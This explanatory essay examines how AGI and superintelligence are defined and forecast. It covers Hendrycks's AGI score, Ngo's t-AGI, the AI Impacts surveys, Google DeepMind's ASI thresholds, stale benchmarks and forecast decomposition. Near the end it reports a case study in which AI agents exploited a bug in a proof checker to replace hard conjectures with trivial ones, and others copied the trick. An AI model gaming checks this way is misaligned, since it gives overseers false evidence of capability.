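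The list has ten broad domains, each contributing up to 10% of a total "AGI score". Each domain's share is split among narrower abilities. General knowledge, for example, gives 2% each to common sense, science, social science, history and culture. One common-sense question is whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. Anyone can assess a model by hand against the description of each ability, using the best tests available at the time. Because there is no fixed set of questions, developers can't simply train a model on the answers, but two assessors may give the same model different scores.

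A score of 100% counts as AGI. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 a score of 27% and GPT-5 a score of 57%:

| Domain (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
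| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The cap on each domain is a strength because developers can't raise the score by improving a model in a domain where it already has full marks. GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics, which covers arithmetic to calculus, so a later model that proves new theorems would score no higher in that domain.

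The total is a simple average, however, so it can hide a missing ability. A model with full marks in nine domains and none in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience, would score 90%. It would retain what it learned in training but remember nothing from the previous day, so its manager would have to repeat the same instructions and corrections every morning. A model with nine-tenths of the marks in every domain would also score 90%, but it could probably hold down a job with some supervision.

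Neither model is AGI by this definition, which requires full marks in every domain. Their total scores are an unreliable measure of how far they are from AGI, because progress has been uneven. The total rose 30 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5, in a little over two years, and at that rate it would rise the remaining 43 points by about 2028 or 2029. But the scores for memory storage, retrieval and speed did not rise at all. A forecaster who extrapolates the total is assuming that these domains will start to improve as soon as the others reach full marks.

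A different average would not entirely fix this. A geometric mean multiplies the ten domain scores together and takes the tenth root. The forgetful model would then get zero, which seems right, but earning a tenth of the marks for memory storage would raise its score to 79%. Publishing the lowest domain score beside the total would be simpler. For GPT-5, that would be "57%, lowest domain 0%".

The score can also understate how useful a model is. A model that can't store memories might keep detailed notes in a file and consult them later. An employer might not care about the missing ability if the notes worked, but Hendrycks and colleagues test the ability itself so that such workarounds don't hide its absence. They say the score does not directly predict automation, so a labour ministry should not use it as a direct forecast.

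### Measuring AGI in hours

*Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) calls a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each one. A 1-minute AGI can answer questions about a short passage or blur part of a photograph. A 1-hour AGI can sit exams, diagnose patients and do most of the individual tasks in office jobs, and a 1-day AGI can review scientific papers or negotiate a business deal. A 1-year AGI can do nearly everything, because people can usually split longer projects into parts. In 2023, Ngo thought existing systems were 1-second AGIs and close to 1-minute AGIs.

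The time limit applies only to the humans. Ngo ignores how long the AI takes and how much computing power it uses, because he expects that an AI that can do a task at all will nearly always be able to do it with a negligible fraction of the world's computers. He chose experts as the comparison because most people have hardly any experience of most tasks, so beating "most humans" at chess means little.

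Ngo thinks length matters because staying coherent over a long period is difficult, even for people. Training on long tasks also takes more computing power and calendar time, and a model on a long task drifts further from anything it saw in training. In the comments he guessed, very roughly, that *t* would grow tenfold every year and a half, which would mean AI could work coherently over several days in six or seven years. Another commenter expected growth to accelerate, because AI that could handle half-hour tasks would automate part of AI research.

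One commenter objected that two tasks which each take about a month, summarising a 10,000-page book and researching a new kind of lidar (a laser sensor), use the time differently. The commenter thought AI might soon do the first but that language models would never do the second, because the researcher spends the month building a web of new concepts that exist nowhere else. Ngo replied that an expert who had a month for the summary would also produce something rich and original, which AI would take much longer to beat. He agreed that AI would not become able to do all one-month tasks at once, but he expected it to happen closer together than people would otherwise think. His reply is fair about the book, but it makes *t* harder to use. If a summary counts as a one-month task only when someone spends a month making it excellent, then a task's length depends on the quality demanded.

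Greenblatt objects to t-AGI partly because he isn't confident that task length will turn out to be the key variable, and he doesn't want to build that assumption into how people talk about capability. He also has little sense of what the t-AGI levels would be like, which one AI has reached, or how anyone would measure this even in principle. When he translated two of his own capability levels into t-AGI terms, he wrote "4 hours" and "2 days" with three question marks after each.

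Time-horizon measurement has largely answered the complaint that nobody could measure a system against Ngo's definition. METR has published models' time horizons at a 50% success rate since March 2025. But a model with a two-hour time horizon is not a 2-hour AGI, because it fails at half of the two-hour tasks. Ngo's definition also requires a system to beat most experts, not just complete the tasks, and it covers most cognitive tasks, whereas METR's tasks come mostly from software work.

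It is still unclear whether task length is the key variable. The results of Mertens and colleagues imply a 50% time horizon of at least an hour and a half on text-based office tasks in mid-2024, provided that models do worse as tasks get longer. That figure depends on their tasks and standard of quality, so a forecaster would have no reason to expect the same figure for lidar research. A time horizon is safest as a measure of progress on a specific kind of work.

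Another commenter, replying to Greenblatt, raised a problem that measurement has not solved. Some models can do better with far more computing power per task, and if a model solves a problem only at absurd expense, it is unclear whether it "can" solve it. The commenter thought the difference in performance between reasonable and absurd budgets might stay small compared with the difference between one model and the next. If so, the choice of budget would not move the date much, but anyone defining a capability level should still state the budget.

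### How wording moves the dates

The AI Impacts surveys show how much a forecast date for human-level AI can depend on the question. Grace and colleagues asked one group of researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked another group when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply.

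An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task, they should be able to do every occupation, so the second date should come no later than the first. In every survey it came at least half a century later:

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
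| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the 2016 date for occupations as 122 years away. For each date, every researcher gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and AI Impacts fits a curve through them. The published date is the year when the average of all the researchers' curves reaches 50%.

Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". The questionnaire contradicts this explanation, because both questions are about capability. Both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", and the second asks when machines *could be built* to carry out each occupation.

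Grace and colleagues suggest that some respondents may have made the same mistake, and that people may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". The questions also differed in other ways. Only the group asked about tasks was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The group asked about occupations first had to estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about jobs like surgery first may well have led them to give later dates for all occupations.

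Grace and colleagues don't know which explanation is right. Since the two definitions describe nearly the same event, most of the gap is probably a framing effect, meaning that the form of the question changed the answer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether researchers really expect generations to pass between AI that does everything better than people and AI that can take over every job. Probably none of them do, but the two questions went to different groups, so no individual had to reconcile the answers. The gap does show that researchers' views about distant dates are loose enough for a change of wording to move them by decades. The effect is much smaller for early dates. In the 2023 survey, the year with a 10% chance was 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations, only ten years apart. A government preparing for an early arrival can therefore put somewhat more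 trust in the surveys than one planning around the median.

The answer format also affects the forecasts. Half the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. In 2023, the first group's answers put a 50% chance of machines doing every task 17 years away and the second group's put it 34 years away, although both groups saw the same definition. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight them equally. The 13-year fall in the date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys still appears to be real, because even the second group's 34 years was less than the 37 years from both formats combined in 2022.

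AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends pooling the two questions and giving a range. In its analysis, researchers give a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This 55-year range is of little use for long-term planning, but it represents the answers better than 2047 or 2116 alone.

The most recent of the four surveys is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, so the 2042 forecast was well over a year old when it appeared. About 10% of the invited researchers replied, and staff at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences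 AI Impacts samples from.

Reporting 2042 as the date when researchers expect "AGI" would also be a mistake. The question was about AI that can do *every* task at lower cost than a human, which is more than almost any definition of AGI requires. Researchers answer very differently when the wording is looser. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes an October 2026 poll in which Cybernews asked 103 researchers about a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said it already existed, and another 24% expected it within two years. The sample was small, and AI had improved for nearly two years since AI Impacts asked its question, so wording can't explain the whole difference. But the same researcher could, without contradiction, have answered "it already exists" to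 Cybernews and "2042" to AI Impacts.

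## Forecasting beyond human level: how to define superintelligence

Like a definition of AGI, a definition of superintelligence has to specify which humans the AI is compared with and on which tasks. It also has to specify how far the AI must surpass those humans. Bostrom's definitions have varied. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) required an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. His 2014 book compares superintelligence only with "humans", in "virtually all domains of interest". Wilks (2019) quotes another Bostrom definition, which Bostrom admits is vague, of intellects that greatly outperform the best current human minds "across many very general cognitive domains".

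Suppose an AI far outclasses every living scientist, engineer and general, but comforts a grieving friend no better than most people do. It meets the version that Wilks quotes, because it has mastered many very general domains, but it fails the 1998 version, which names social skills. A defence ministry should forecast the looser version, because the ministry would face most of the danger before the AI's social skills improved.

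In some domains, such as tic-tac-toe, where two careful players always draw, nothing can be much better than humans. Yudkowsky's 2016 wiki entry *Superintelligent* therefore requires that, in every cognitive domain, an AI be either better than all humans by a significant margin or "optimal", meaning that nothing could do better. Without the second option, a strict judge could always deny that superintelligence had arrived.

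### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's book describes three forms, which *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for a reading group, summarises:

- *Speed superintelligence* does what a human mind can do, but much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it would get through a year of thinking in about 53 minutes.
- *Collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects working together. It is best at work that people can split into parts. According to EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, it must vastly outperform "any current cognitive system", which presumably includes today's companies.
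- *Quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and can do things that people in practice can't, much as people can do things that other animals can't.

The forms of superintelligence suit different tasks. In an example from the reading group's notes, a person working at ten times normal speed would look up a fact online in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching side by side would be only a bit faster than one. Bostrom thinks each form could eventually lead to the others, so they would all end up able to do the same things.

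The differences matter to forecasters because software is easy to copy. If a laboratory builds a human-level AI in 2030 and runs a million copies of it a month later, someone who counts the collective form might date superintelligence to 2030. Someone who requires quality would wait for a system that has ideas no human could have had. In 1998 Bostrom said that companies and the scientific community were not superintelligences, partly because they do worse than a single brain in many fields. For instance, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". Any one of the million copies could hold such a conversation, but only about as well as a person.

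It is also uncertain how much adding more minds helps. One member of the reading group argued that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, which he blamed on poor organisation. The number of scientists probably grew about as much, he said, so total output hardly changed. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries, and one doubted that science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s. The replies seem more plausible, but under either explanation a million copies would achieve far less than a million times as much as one.

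### Google DeepMind's definitions

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) are much more specific in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*. They define AGI as a system roughly as intelligent as a single human, which performs at the median human level on most cognitive tasks. They equate this with "Competent AGI" on the scale of Morris and colleagues, a level that is harder to reach than it sounds. They also expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, since current models already are.

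Genewein and colleagues define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as an AI that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and in virtually all domains of human activity. AlphaGo doesn't qualify because it beat the best players at Go but could do nothing else. The definition uses groups because a single AI may run as millions of copies, and it is hard to say whether those are one mind or many. Comparing the AI with an organisation avoids having to decide. The AI must beat the best result that a large, well-coordinated group could achieve, whether that comes from its most brilliant member or a team of the ideal size. In poetry, for example, the AI would have to beat the group's best poet if that person writes better alone than with a team.

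At a minimum, they say, the AI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and knowledge available in 2010. It should also be faster, perhaps by ten times or more. A group of 30,000 experts would put in 300,000 person-years, about as much as a whole specialised research field or a large corporation, while the AI would have a year at most.

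If a judge reads the speed condition literally, an AI could fail it because of the pace of the physical world, which Genewein and colleagues list among the limits on any superintelligence. The experts could fit a five-year drug trial into their decade, but no AI could finish the same trial in six months. Anyone who adopts this definition should apply the factor of ten only to the time spent thinking, or exclude tasks that consist mostly of waiting.

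### Why the experts have 2010 technology

People become more capable as their tools and education improve, so the standard for an AI that must beat "humans" keeps rising. Suppose experts compete with an AI to design a fusion reactor, and they may use anything they can invent in ten years. They could spend the first six years building a superintelligence, have it design the reactor, and tie with the AI. Under those rules, humans could match a superintelligence at almost anything, so no AI would count as one.

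Genewein and colleagues avoid this by freezing the experts' technology at 2010, because they think even a decade of work from that starting point would not produce superintelligence. There is some historical support for this, since the whole world started from 2010 technology and the best-known language model ten years later, GPT-3, was far from AGI. Greenblatt's January 2023 cut-off for TED-AI serves much the same purpose.

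The frozen date keeps the threshold stable, but over time the experts become less like the people an AI would face. Biologists in 2010 did not have AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. By 2035 an AI might beat a 2010 research field by a wide margin and still add little to what a drug company could already do with ordinary software. Someone who wants to know when AI could outmanoeuvre governments should compare it with governments that have the AI available at that time.

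### The human-obsolescence test

Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition that needs no fixed date. An AI would count as superintelligent once it performed virtually as well alone as with help from a large group of people. Testers could give one set of problems to the AI alone and a similar set to the AI working with a thousand specialists. The specialists' work would be obsolete if their help made no difference to the results.

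They reject this "human obsolescence" definition for two reasons. First, it sets a higher bar, possibly much higher, because people may be able to use AI to extend their own abilities far into the superhuman range. For example, an AI might design better bridges than any engineering firm and still do slightly better when a local engineer mentions that the river floods. Second, they think the definition could mislead people into believing that humans would be obsolete, which they consider far from true. Even if people could add no useful thinking, somebody would still have to use the AI to produce things that people found worthwhile.

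The worry about a mistake is mostly an objection to the name. Genewein and colleagues have good reason to choose another definition because of where this one sets the threshold, but some forecasters need exactly that threshold. A labour ministry that wants to know when skilled workers will have nothing left to contribute should use this test. Testers would also find it easier to hire a thousand specialists than thirty thousand.

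A more serious problem is that the test result depends on how many copies of the AI are running. If a million copies, each no better than a good human engineer, are already at work, adding a thousand human engineers enlarges the workforce by 0.1% and probably makes no measurable difference. The AI would then pass even though no copy was better than the people. The test therefore has to fix both the number of AI copies and the number of people.

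### The Legg-Hutter measure

In their report, Genewein and colleagues deliberately keep both thresholds coarse. They justify this with a theoretical measure of intelligence published in 2007 by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both contributed to the report. Legg and Hutter had compared many existing definitions of intelligence and found that they converge on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012).

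Their measure turns this into a score. Imagine every task that a computer could in principle simulate and mark, from tic-tac-toe to running a hospital. An agent attempts all of them, and its score is its average reward, with simpler tasks counting for more:

score = sum over all tasks of 2^(−*K*) × expected reward

Here *K* is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the task. Each extra bit halves the task's weight, so a task with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

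The agent with the highest possible score is called AIXI, or Universal AI, and it can be defined mathematically but not run on any computer. Every other agent falls below it on a continuous scale. Genewein and colleagues therefore see no need to say exactly where AGI and superintelligence lie on that scale, as long as superintelligence scores much higher than AGI.

That is reasonable for a report about how AI might get from one to the other. But a forecast needs a boundary, and the measure can't provide one because nobody can calculate any system's score. The score also covers countless tasks that no one cares about. Genewein and colleagues suggest that one could restrict it to tasks of current or future human interest, although a strict restriction would invalidate many of the mathematical guarantees about AIXI. They also point out that two agents with similar scores can be good at very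 different things, so even a known score wouldn't be enough to tell what a system is good at.

### How the gap changes when a bar moves

An AI that matches but doesn't exceed experts across a broad range of tasks falls between Genewein and colleagues' two thresholds. They think it would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, which makes sense because no person is an expert at everything.

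*What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the online essay *Keep the Future Human*, divides the same range differently. It calls AI "expert-competitive" if it does most tasks at the level of a human expert. "Full" AGI must match or beat top experts at essentially all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence must outperform humanity's collective expertise. The chapter's bar for superintelligence is close to Google DeepMind's, but its bar for AGI is far higher.

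Suppose one forecaster expects AI to reach each level in the years below. The dates are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Level | Imagined date | Whose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Median human on most cognitive tasks | 2029 | AGI for Genewein and colleagues |
| Human expert on most tasks | 2031 | "Expert-competitive" AI for Keep the Future Human |
| Top expert on essentially all cognitive tasks | 2033 | "Full" AGI for Keep the Future Human |
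| Much smarter than the best humans in practically every field | 2034 | Superintelligence for Bostrom in 1998 |
| Better than tens of thousands of experts, and ten times as fast | 2036 | Superintelligence for Genewein and colleagues |
| People can no longer improve its results | 2041 | Human obsolescence |

The same forecast can give very different gaps between AGI and superintelligence, depending on the definitions. The gap is seven years if the forecaster uses Google DeepMind's thresholds for both, and three if she starts from "full" AGI instead. If she also uses Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence, it falls to one year. The gap from median-level AGI to human obsolescence is twelve years. People who disagree about whether takeoff will be fast or slow should first check that they are measuring between the same levels. Forecasters who measure from an automated coder, an AI that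 fully automates coding, are measuring yet another gap.

The levels may not arrive in this order. If a company could run 100,000 copies of its "full" AGI in 2033 and the copies cooperated well, they might beat the 30,000 experts that year, before any single copy was much smarter than the best humans. The gap would then depend largely on computing power. Genewein and colleagues estimate that *effective compute*, computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, going from a thousand copies of an AI to a million would take three years if each copy needed the same amount of effective compute. They also cite an estimate that the number of copies could grow 25-fold a year, which would shorten this to about two years. It is still unclear whether a large enough group of AGIs would be superhuman at most tasks or only at those that divide neatly into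 parts.

### Evidence that could stand in for the experts

Genewein and colleagues admit that their definition leads to "completely impractical benchmarks". Applying it literally would require employing 30,000 experts for ten years, and they would have to forget everything they had learned since 2010. The definition is nearly useless as a literal test, but it can still describe what a forecaster means, just as people can be confident that a modern army would beat a medieval one without staging the battle.

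For some problems, past research already shows how well humans do. If a research field worked on a question for decades and had not answered it by 2020, an AI that answers it in a week has beaten something close to the imaginary team. Genewein and colleagues mention one candidate, a 2026 proof by OpenAI's AI about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. If the proof holds up, it is impressive evidence of the AI's ability in mathematics, but that ability may not carry over to fields that need laboratories. People also hear more about the problems that AI solves than about those it fails to solve. A fairer test would use problems chosen in advance from many fields, including medicine and engineering.

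Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a different kind of historical test. He asks whether an AI with only the information available to Einstein in the early 1900s could come up with general relativity. In 2025 he said the answer was clearly no. To run this test properly, developers would need a capable model trained only on material available to Einstein at the time. Even then, success would show only that the AI could match one extraordinary person in one field.

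Contests between AIs avoid the need for human opponents. Chess engines are far better than any human player, and their developers rank them by having them play each other. Genewein and colleagues suggest extending this approach and also having AIs write tests for other AIs. These methods can show that one system is better than another, but not where a large human organisation would rank.

Testers could estimate how the AI would fare against thousands of people by having it compete for a month with one expert, then with teams of 5, 25 and 125. If its lead shrank as the teams grew, it would probably lose to thousands. A steady lead would make the claim of superintelligence more credible, although going from 125 people to 30,000 and from a month to a decade would still be a very long extrapolation.

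Genewein and colleagues also list rising economic productivity as indirect evidence. Productivity covers many kinds of work at once, but it depends on how widely people use the AI, so the evidence could come years late.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) relies much less on comparisons with people. Chojecki scores AI on ten qualities, such as planning, memory and autonomy, and combines the scores in a geometric mean so that one serious weakness drags down the total. He also measures how much an AI's capability grows for each unit of resources it chooses to use, and offers a proof that an agent that improves fast enough will eventually become superintelligent. These quantities are measurable. But each of the ten scores stops rising at a reference level, such as the performance of an expert team, so an AI that equals the team and one that is a hundred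 times better could get the same score. Forecasters who use the proof must also estimate how long the improvement would continue, which is much of what people disagree about.

A capable AI may also find a way to score well on any automated test without doing the work. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers, but an outsider who saw only the scores would have thought the group was brilliant at mathematics. A drug that cures patients in an independent trial would be much harder to fake.

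## Choosing how detailed a threshold should be

Thresholds vary in how detailed they are. "AI scores 90% on this set of mathematics problems" is very detailed, and anyone who has the problems can check it. "AI makes AI development ten times faster" is much broader and harder to check. "AI can do all the coding at an AI company without human help" is in between. All three could describe the same few years of progress, but some are more useful than others for forecasting what comes next.

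### The case for a middle level

An exchange on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, contains an argument for a middle level of detail. In the comments under AISafety.info's *What are the differences between AGI, transformative AI, and superintelligence?*, one reader suggested adding Greenblatt's levels, which rate an AI by how much it adds to the labour of AI research. Algon, who was working on the article, liked Greenblatt's sketches of what AI could do at each level, but had tried to draft a paragraph about them and "struggled to articulate why readers should care".

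The reply was that such levels help people think concretely about how AI might progress, because they follow part of the real chain of causes in reasonable detail. A threshold that is too detailed obscures the overall picture, takes too much effort to use, and may become irrelevant as soon as something in AI changes. One that is too abstract lumps together causes that forecasters need to keep apart. The commenter's example was "AI that speeds up AI development by a factor of N", which may seem more useful than a measure of research labour but also depends on many other things.

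Forecasting when a bridge will open involves the same choice. Counting rivets is tedious, and the count stops tracking progress if the engineers switch to welding. "Construction is going twice as fast" could mean more workers, better weather or a simpler design, and the good weather may not last. It is more useful to forecast when the builders will finish the foundations and when they will finish the deck, because the deck depends on the foundations and the two jobs can run into different problems.

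The commenter offered no evidence for any of this. There is plenty, however, for the warning about too much detail.

### How narrow tests go stale

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI released in July 2025, when the best AI model solved about 5% of them. By September 2026, fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to tell good models apart.

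In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of its problems, and Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43. If enough of the original answers were wrong, even a perfect mathematician could not have scored 90% on the original Tier 4. Anyone who forecast in 2025 when AI would reach that score would have to decide afterwards which version the forecast was about.

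SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, had more serious flaws. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes an audit that OpenAI released in February 2026. The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or 82 problems, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Those 82 make up 16% of the whole set, so a programmer who solved all 500 correctly might score only 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model could therefore pass a faulty test by repeating a remembered answer, so a score of 95% might reflect memory as much as skill.

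Even a test without errors can mislead if it stands in for something harder. *Towards Better Milestones for Monitoring AI Capabilities* calls this "the problem of proxy tasks". People wanted to know when computers would be able to think, which is hard to measure, so they asked when computers would play good chess. Similarly, they asked when AI would pass the bar exam because they wanted to know when it could practise law. Both proxies were unexpectedly easy for AI. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but two decades later computers still couldn't hold a sensible conversation about the game.

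Adding more tests doesn't fully solve this. Economists who study automation used to look at whole occupations and now mostly look at tasks, because AI affects different parts of a job differently. The OECD thinks single tasks are also a poor unit for assessing AI, because most of them require several related abilities at once. Its indicators describe levels of AI performance in nine domains, including language, creativity and handling objects, and compare those levels with human skills.

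Nine domains are far easier to keep track of than thousands of tasks, but the OECD's levels aren't steps towards any particular event. If AI goes up a level in creativity, a forecaster can't tell from the scheme whether it is any closer to running a laboratory or replacing a sales team. They would still have to work out which levels AI needs in which domains to do either. A moderately detailed threshold is most useful when reaching it makes the next event possible or more likely.

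### What an abstract threshold hides

*There is no IQ for AI* argues that the picture of AI climbing a single scale is "specifically inadequate to reason about AI progress". It observes that people often reason as if an AI had an IQ, though nearly everyone would deny that it has one, and gives as an example the graphs in an essay by Christiano on takeoff speeds. A single scale doesn't suit AI with skills as uneven as today's. Forecasters who know only that an AI's "intelligence" will double can't tell whether it will get any better at its weakest skills.

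Speed of development has a similar problem, because a company could speed up by buying chips while its AI's ability to do research stayed the same.

*Four views of AI automation* separates four levels that a single measure of automation would combine: the model, the researcher, the lab and the economy. The model level covers how much an AI can do by itself, which METR's time horizons measure. The researcher level covers how much faster a person works with AI tools. The essay favors the lab's point of view because every serious AI lab wants to automate itself.

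Progress at one level doesn't always produce progress at another. A model might be able to work alone for a week while its lab gains very little, because senior staff insist on checking every result and have time to check only three a day. Someone who hears that "AI research is 20% automated" can't tell whether the model or the checking is the limit. Automation could rise much more suddenly if the limit is the checking, since the lab could drop the checks in an afternoon.

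### What an intermediate step adds

Ana and Ben both give a 30% chance that superintelligence will exist by 2040. Both also think that AI has to automate coding completely before that can happen. Each forecast is therefore the product of two numbers, the chance that AI automates coding in time and the chance that superintelligence follows by 2040 if it does:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates coding in time | 90% | 35% |
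| Superintelligence follows by 2040 | 33% | 86% |
| Forecast today | 30% | 30% |
| Forecast once AI has automated coding | 33% | 86% |

Ana and Ben give similar forecasts for superintelligence but for different reasons, and someone who asked only about superintelligence would miss the disagreement. Ana thinks coding is the easy part, and that something else, perhaps a shortage of chips for experiments, will probably keep AI from going much further. Ben doubts that AI will automate coding, but sees little that could stop it afterwards. If AI does automate coding, Ana's forecast for superintelligence will rise by three percentage points and Ben's by 56, so a government that trusts Ben would need to act urgently, while one that trusts Ana could continue largely as before.

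(The 33% and 86% are averages over the dates when the milestone might arrive. If AI automated coding in 2028, both forecasts should go higher, because twelve years would be left for the rest. If it happened in 2039, both should be much lower.)

Each forecaster can also use the two numbers to decide what to study. If evidence about coding raised Ben's 35% to 50%, his forecast of superintelligence would rise to 43%, so he should follow progress in coding closely. Ana's forecast would reach only 33% even if she became certain about coding, so she would learn more by studying how much research a company can do with a fixed supply of chips.

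The milestone also tests their views, perhaps ten years before anyone can settle the question about 2040. Ana gave it 90% and Ben 35%, so its arrival is about 2.6 times as likely if she is right about AI as if he is. If it arrives, people who had trusted both equally should give Ana's view a weight of 72% and Ben's 28%. Their own forecast for 2040 would rise from 30% to 48% (0.72 × 33% + 0.28 × 86%). One correct forecast is not much to judge anyone by, and a few more milestones would help.

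An intermediate step adds very little if everybody is sure it will happen, or if it would hardly change anyone's forecast of the outcome. Before adopting one, it helps to ask people who disagree whether it would change their minds. Cotra did this in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. She asked what he would think if a small team built an agent reliable enough to do someone's shopping or plan a wedding, but too slow and expensive to sell. He replied that this "would be super convincing", because he didn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. He had seen no sign that more computing power alone would make AI that reliable. His position was thus a bit like Ben's, and Cotra had found an event that would change his mind long before the economy changed.

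### How extra steps can distort a forecast

Even if one intermediate step helps, adding five more can make a forecast too low. Six steps with an 80% chance each give an overall chance of only 26% (0.8^6), so a forecaster who considers each step likely will end up calling the outcome unlikely. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy".

Six steps at 80% each do multiply to 26%, so any mistake must be in the 80% estimates. People tend to judge each step separately, when they should ask how likely it is *given that all the earlier steps have happened*. If AI has already passed five steps, it is probably doing better than expected, and its chance of passing the sixth should go up. Chances of 80%, 85%, 90%, 93%, 95% and 97% multiply to 52%, twice as high. People are also reluctant to give even an almost certain step 98%. And a list of steps describes only one route to an outcome that may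 have several.

Yudkowsky uses the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, and pointed out that a 50% chance at each would give him about a 2% chance overall. Trump won the nomination, which proves little by itself because 2% events do happen. But surviving four stages is evidence about a candidate's chances in the fifth.

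More detail can also push a forecast up. In *Extensional versus intuitive reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some people how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than a thousand people. They asked others about an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The second group gave higher estimates, which can't be right, since every such flood in California is also a flood in North America. A vivid story about how AI will transform the world could seem too likely for the same reason. So people may overestimate the probability of a detailed story when they judge it as a whole, and underestimate it when they multiply the probabilities of its steps. It makes sense to try both methods and look for the mistake if the answers are far apart.

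Splitting an estimate into parts has had mixed results in research. In *Judgmental decomposition* (1994), MacGregor and Armstrong had people estimate quantities either directly or by estimating several components and multiplying them. Splitting improved the estimates when the quantity was extreme and people had little idea of its size, but otherwise it often made them worse. Forecasts of superintelligence are uncertain enough to benefit, but the study tested estimates of quantities with known answers, not the probability of an event that has never happened. The results weakly support splitting an AI forecast, and the cases where splitting made estimates worse are a good reason not to do it automatically.

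In any case, using few steps limits how much errors compound. If someone sets each probability 10% below its correct value, a forecast with two steps comes out 19% too low, and one with six steps comes out 47% too low. Ana and Ben get most of the benefit from a single step. Using few steps also makes it harder to cheat, because a forecaster who already has a conclusion in mind can quite easily reach it by adjusting six numbers a little.

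### When the step comes from a wrong theory

Ana and Ben can multiply their numbers only because they both assume that superintelligence requires automated coding. Perhaps it doesn't. If Ben thought there was still a 20% chance of superintelligence by 2040 in the event that AI never fully automated coding, he would have to add a term:

0.35 × 0.86 + 0.65 × 0.20 = 0.43

His forecast would be 43% instead of 30%. The extra 13 points come entirely from a route that the original milestone left out.

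Forecasters disagree about how AI will come to have large effects. Many of the milestones they use are based on the assumption that AI will automate AI research first and that most of the large effects will follow from this. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* instead predicts that most of the economic gains will come from using AI across ordinary work rather than in research and development, both before and after AI surpasses people at all relevant tasks.

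*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* summarises part of Epoch AI's reasoning. Epoch AI argues that even AI research requires long-term planning, research taste and computer skills, which AI will probably acquire later than abstract reasoning. On this view, by the time AI has these skills, it will already be able to do many other remote jobs and will have spread through the economy. The writer still thinks automated AI research is the more likely main route to explosive growth, but admits to having thought about it less than Epoch AI's staff.

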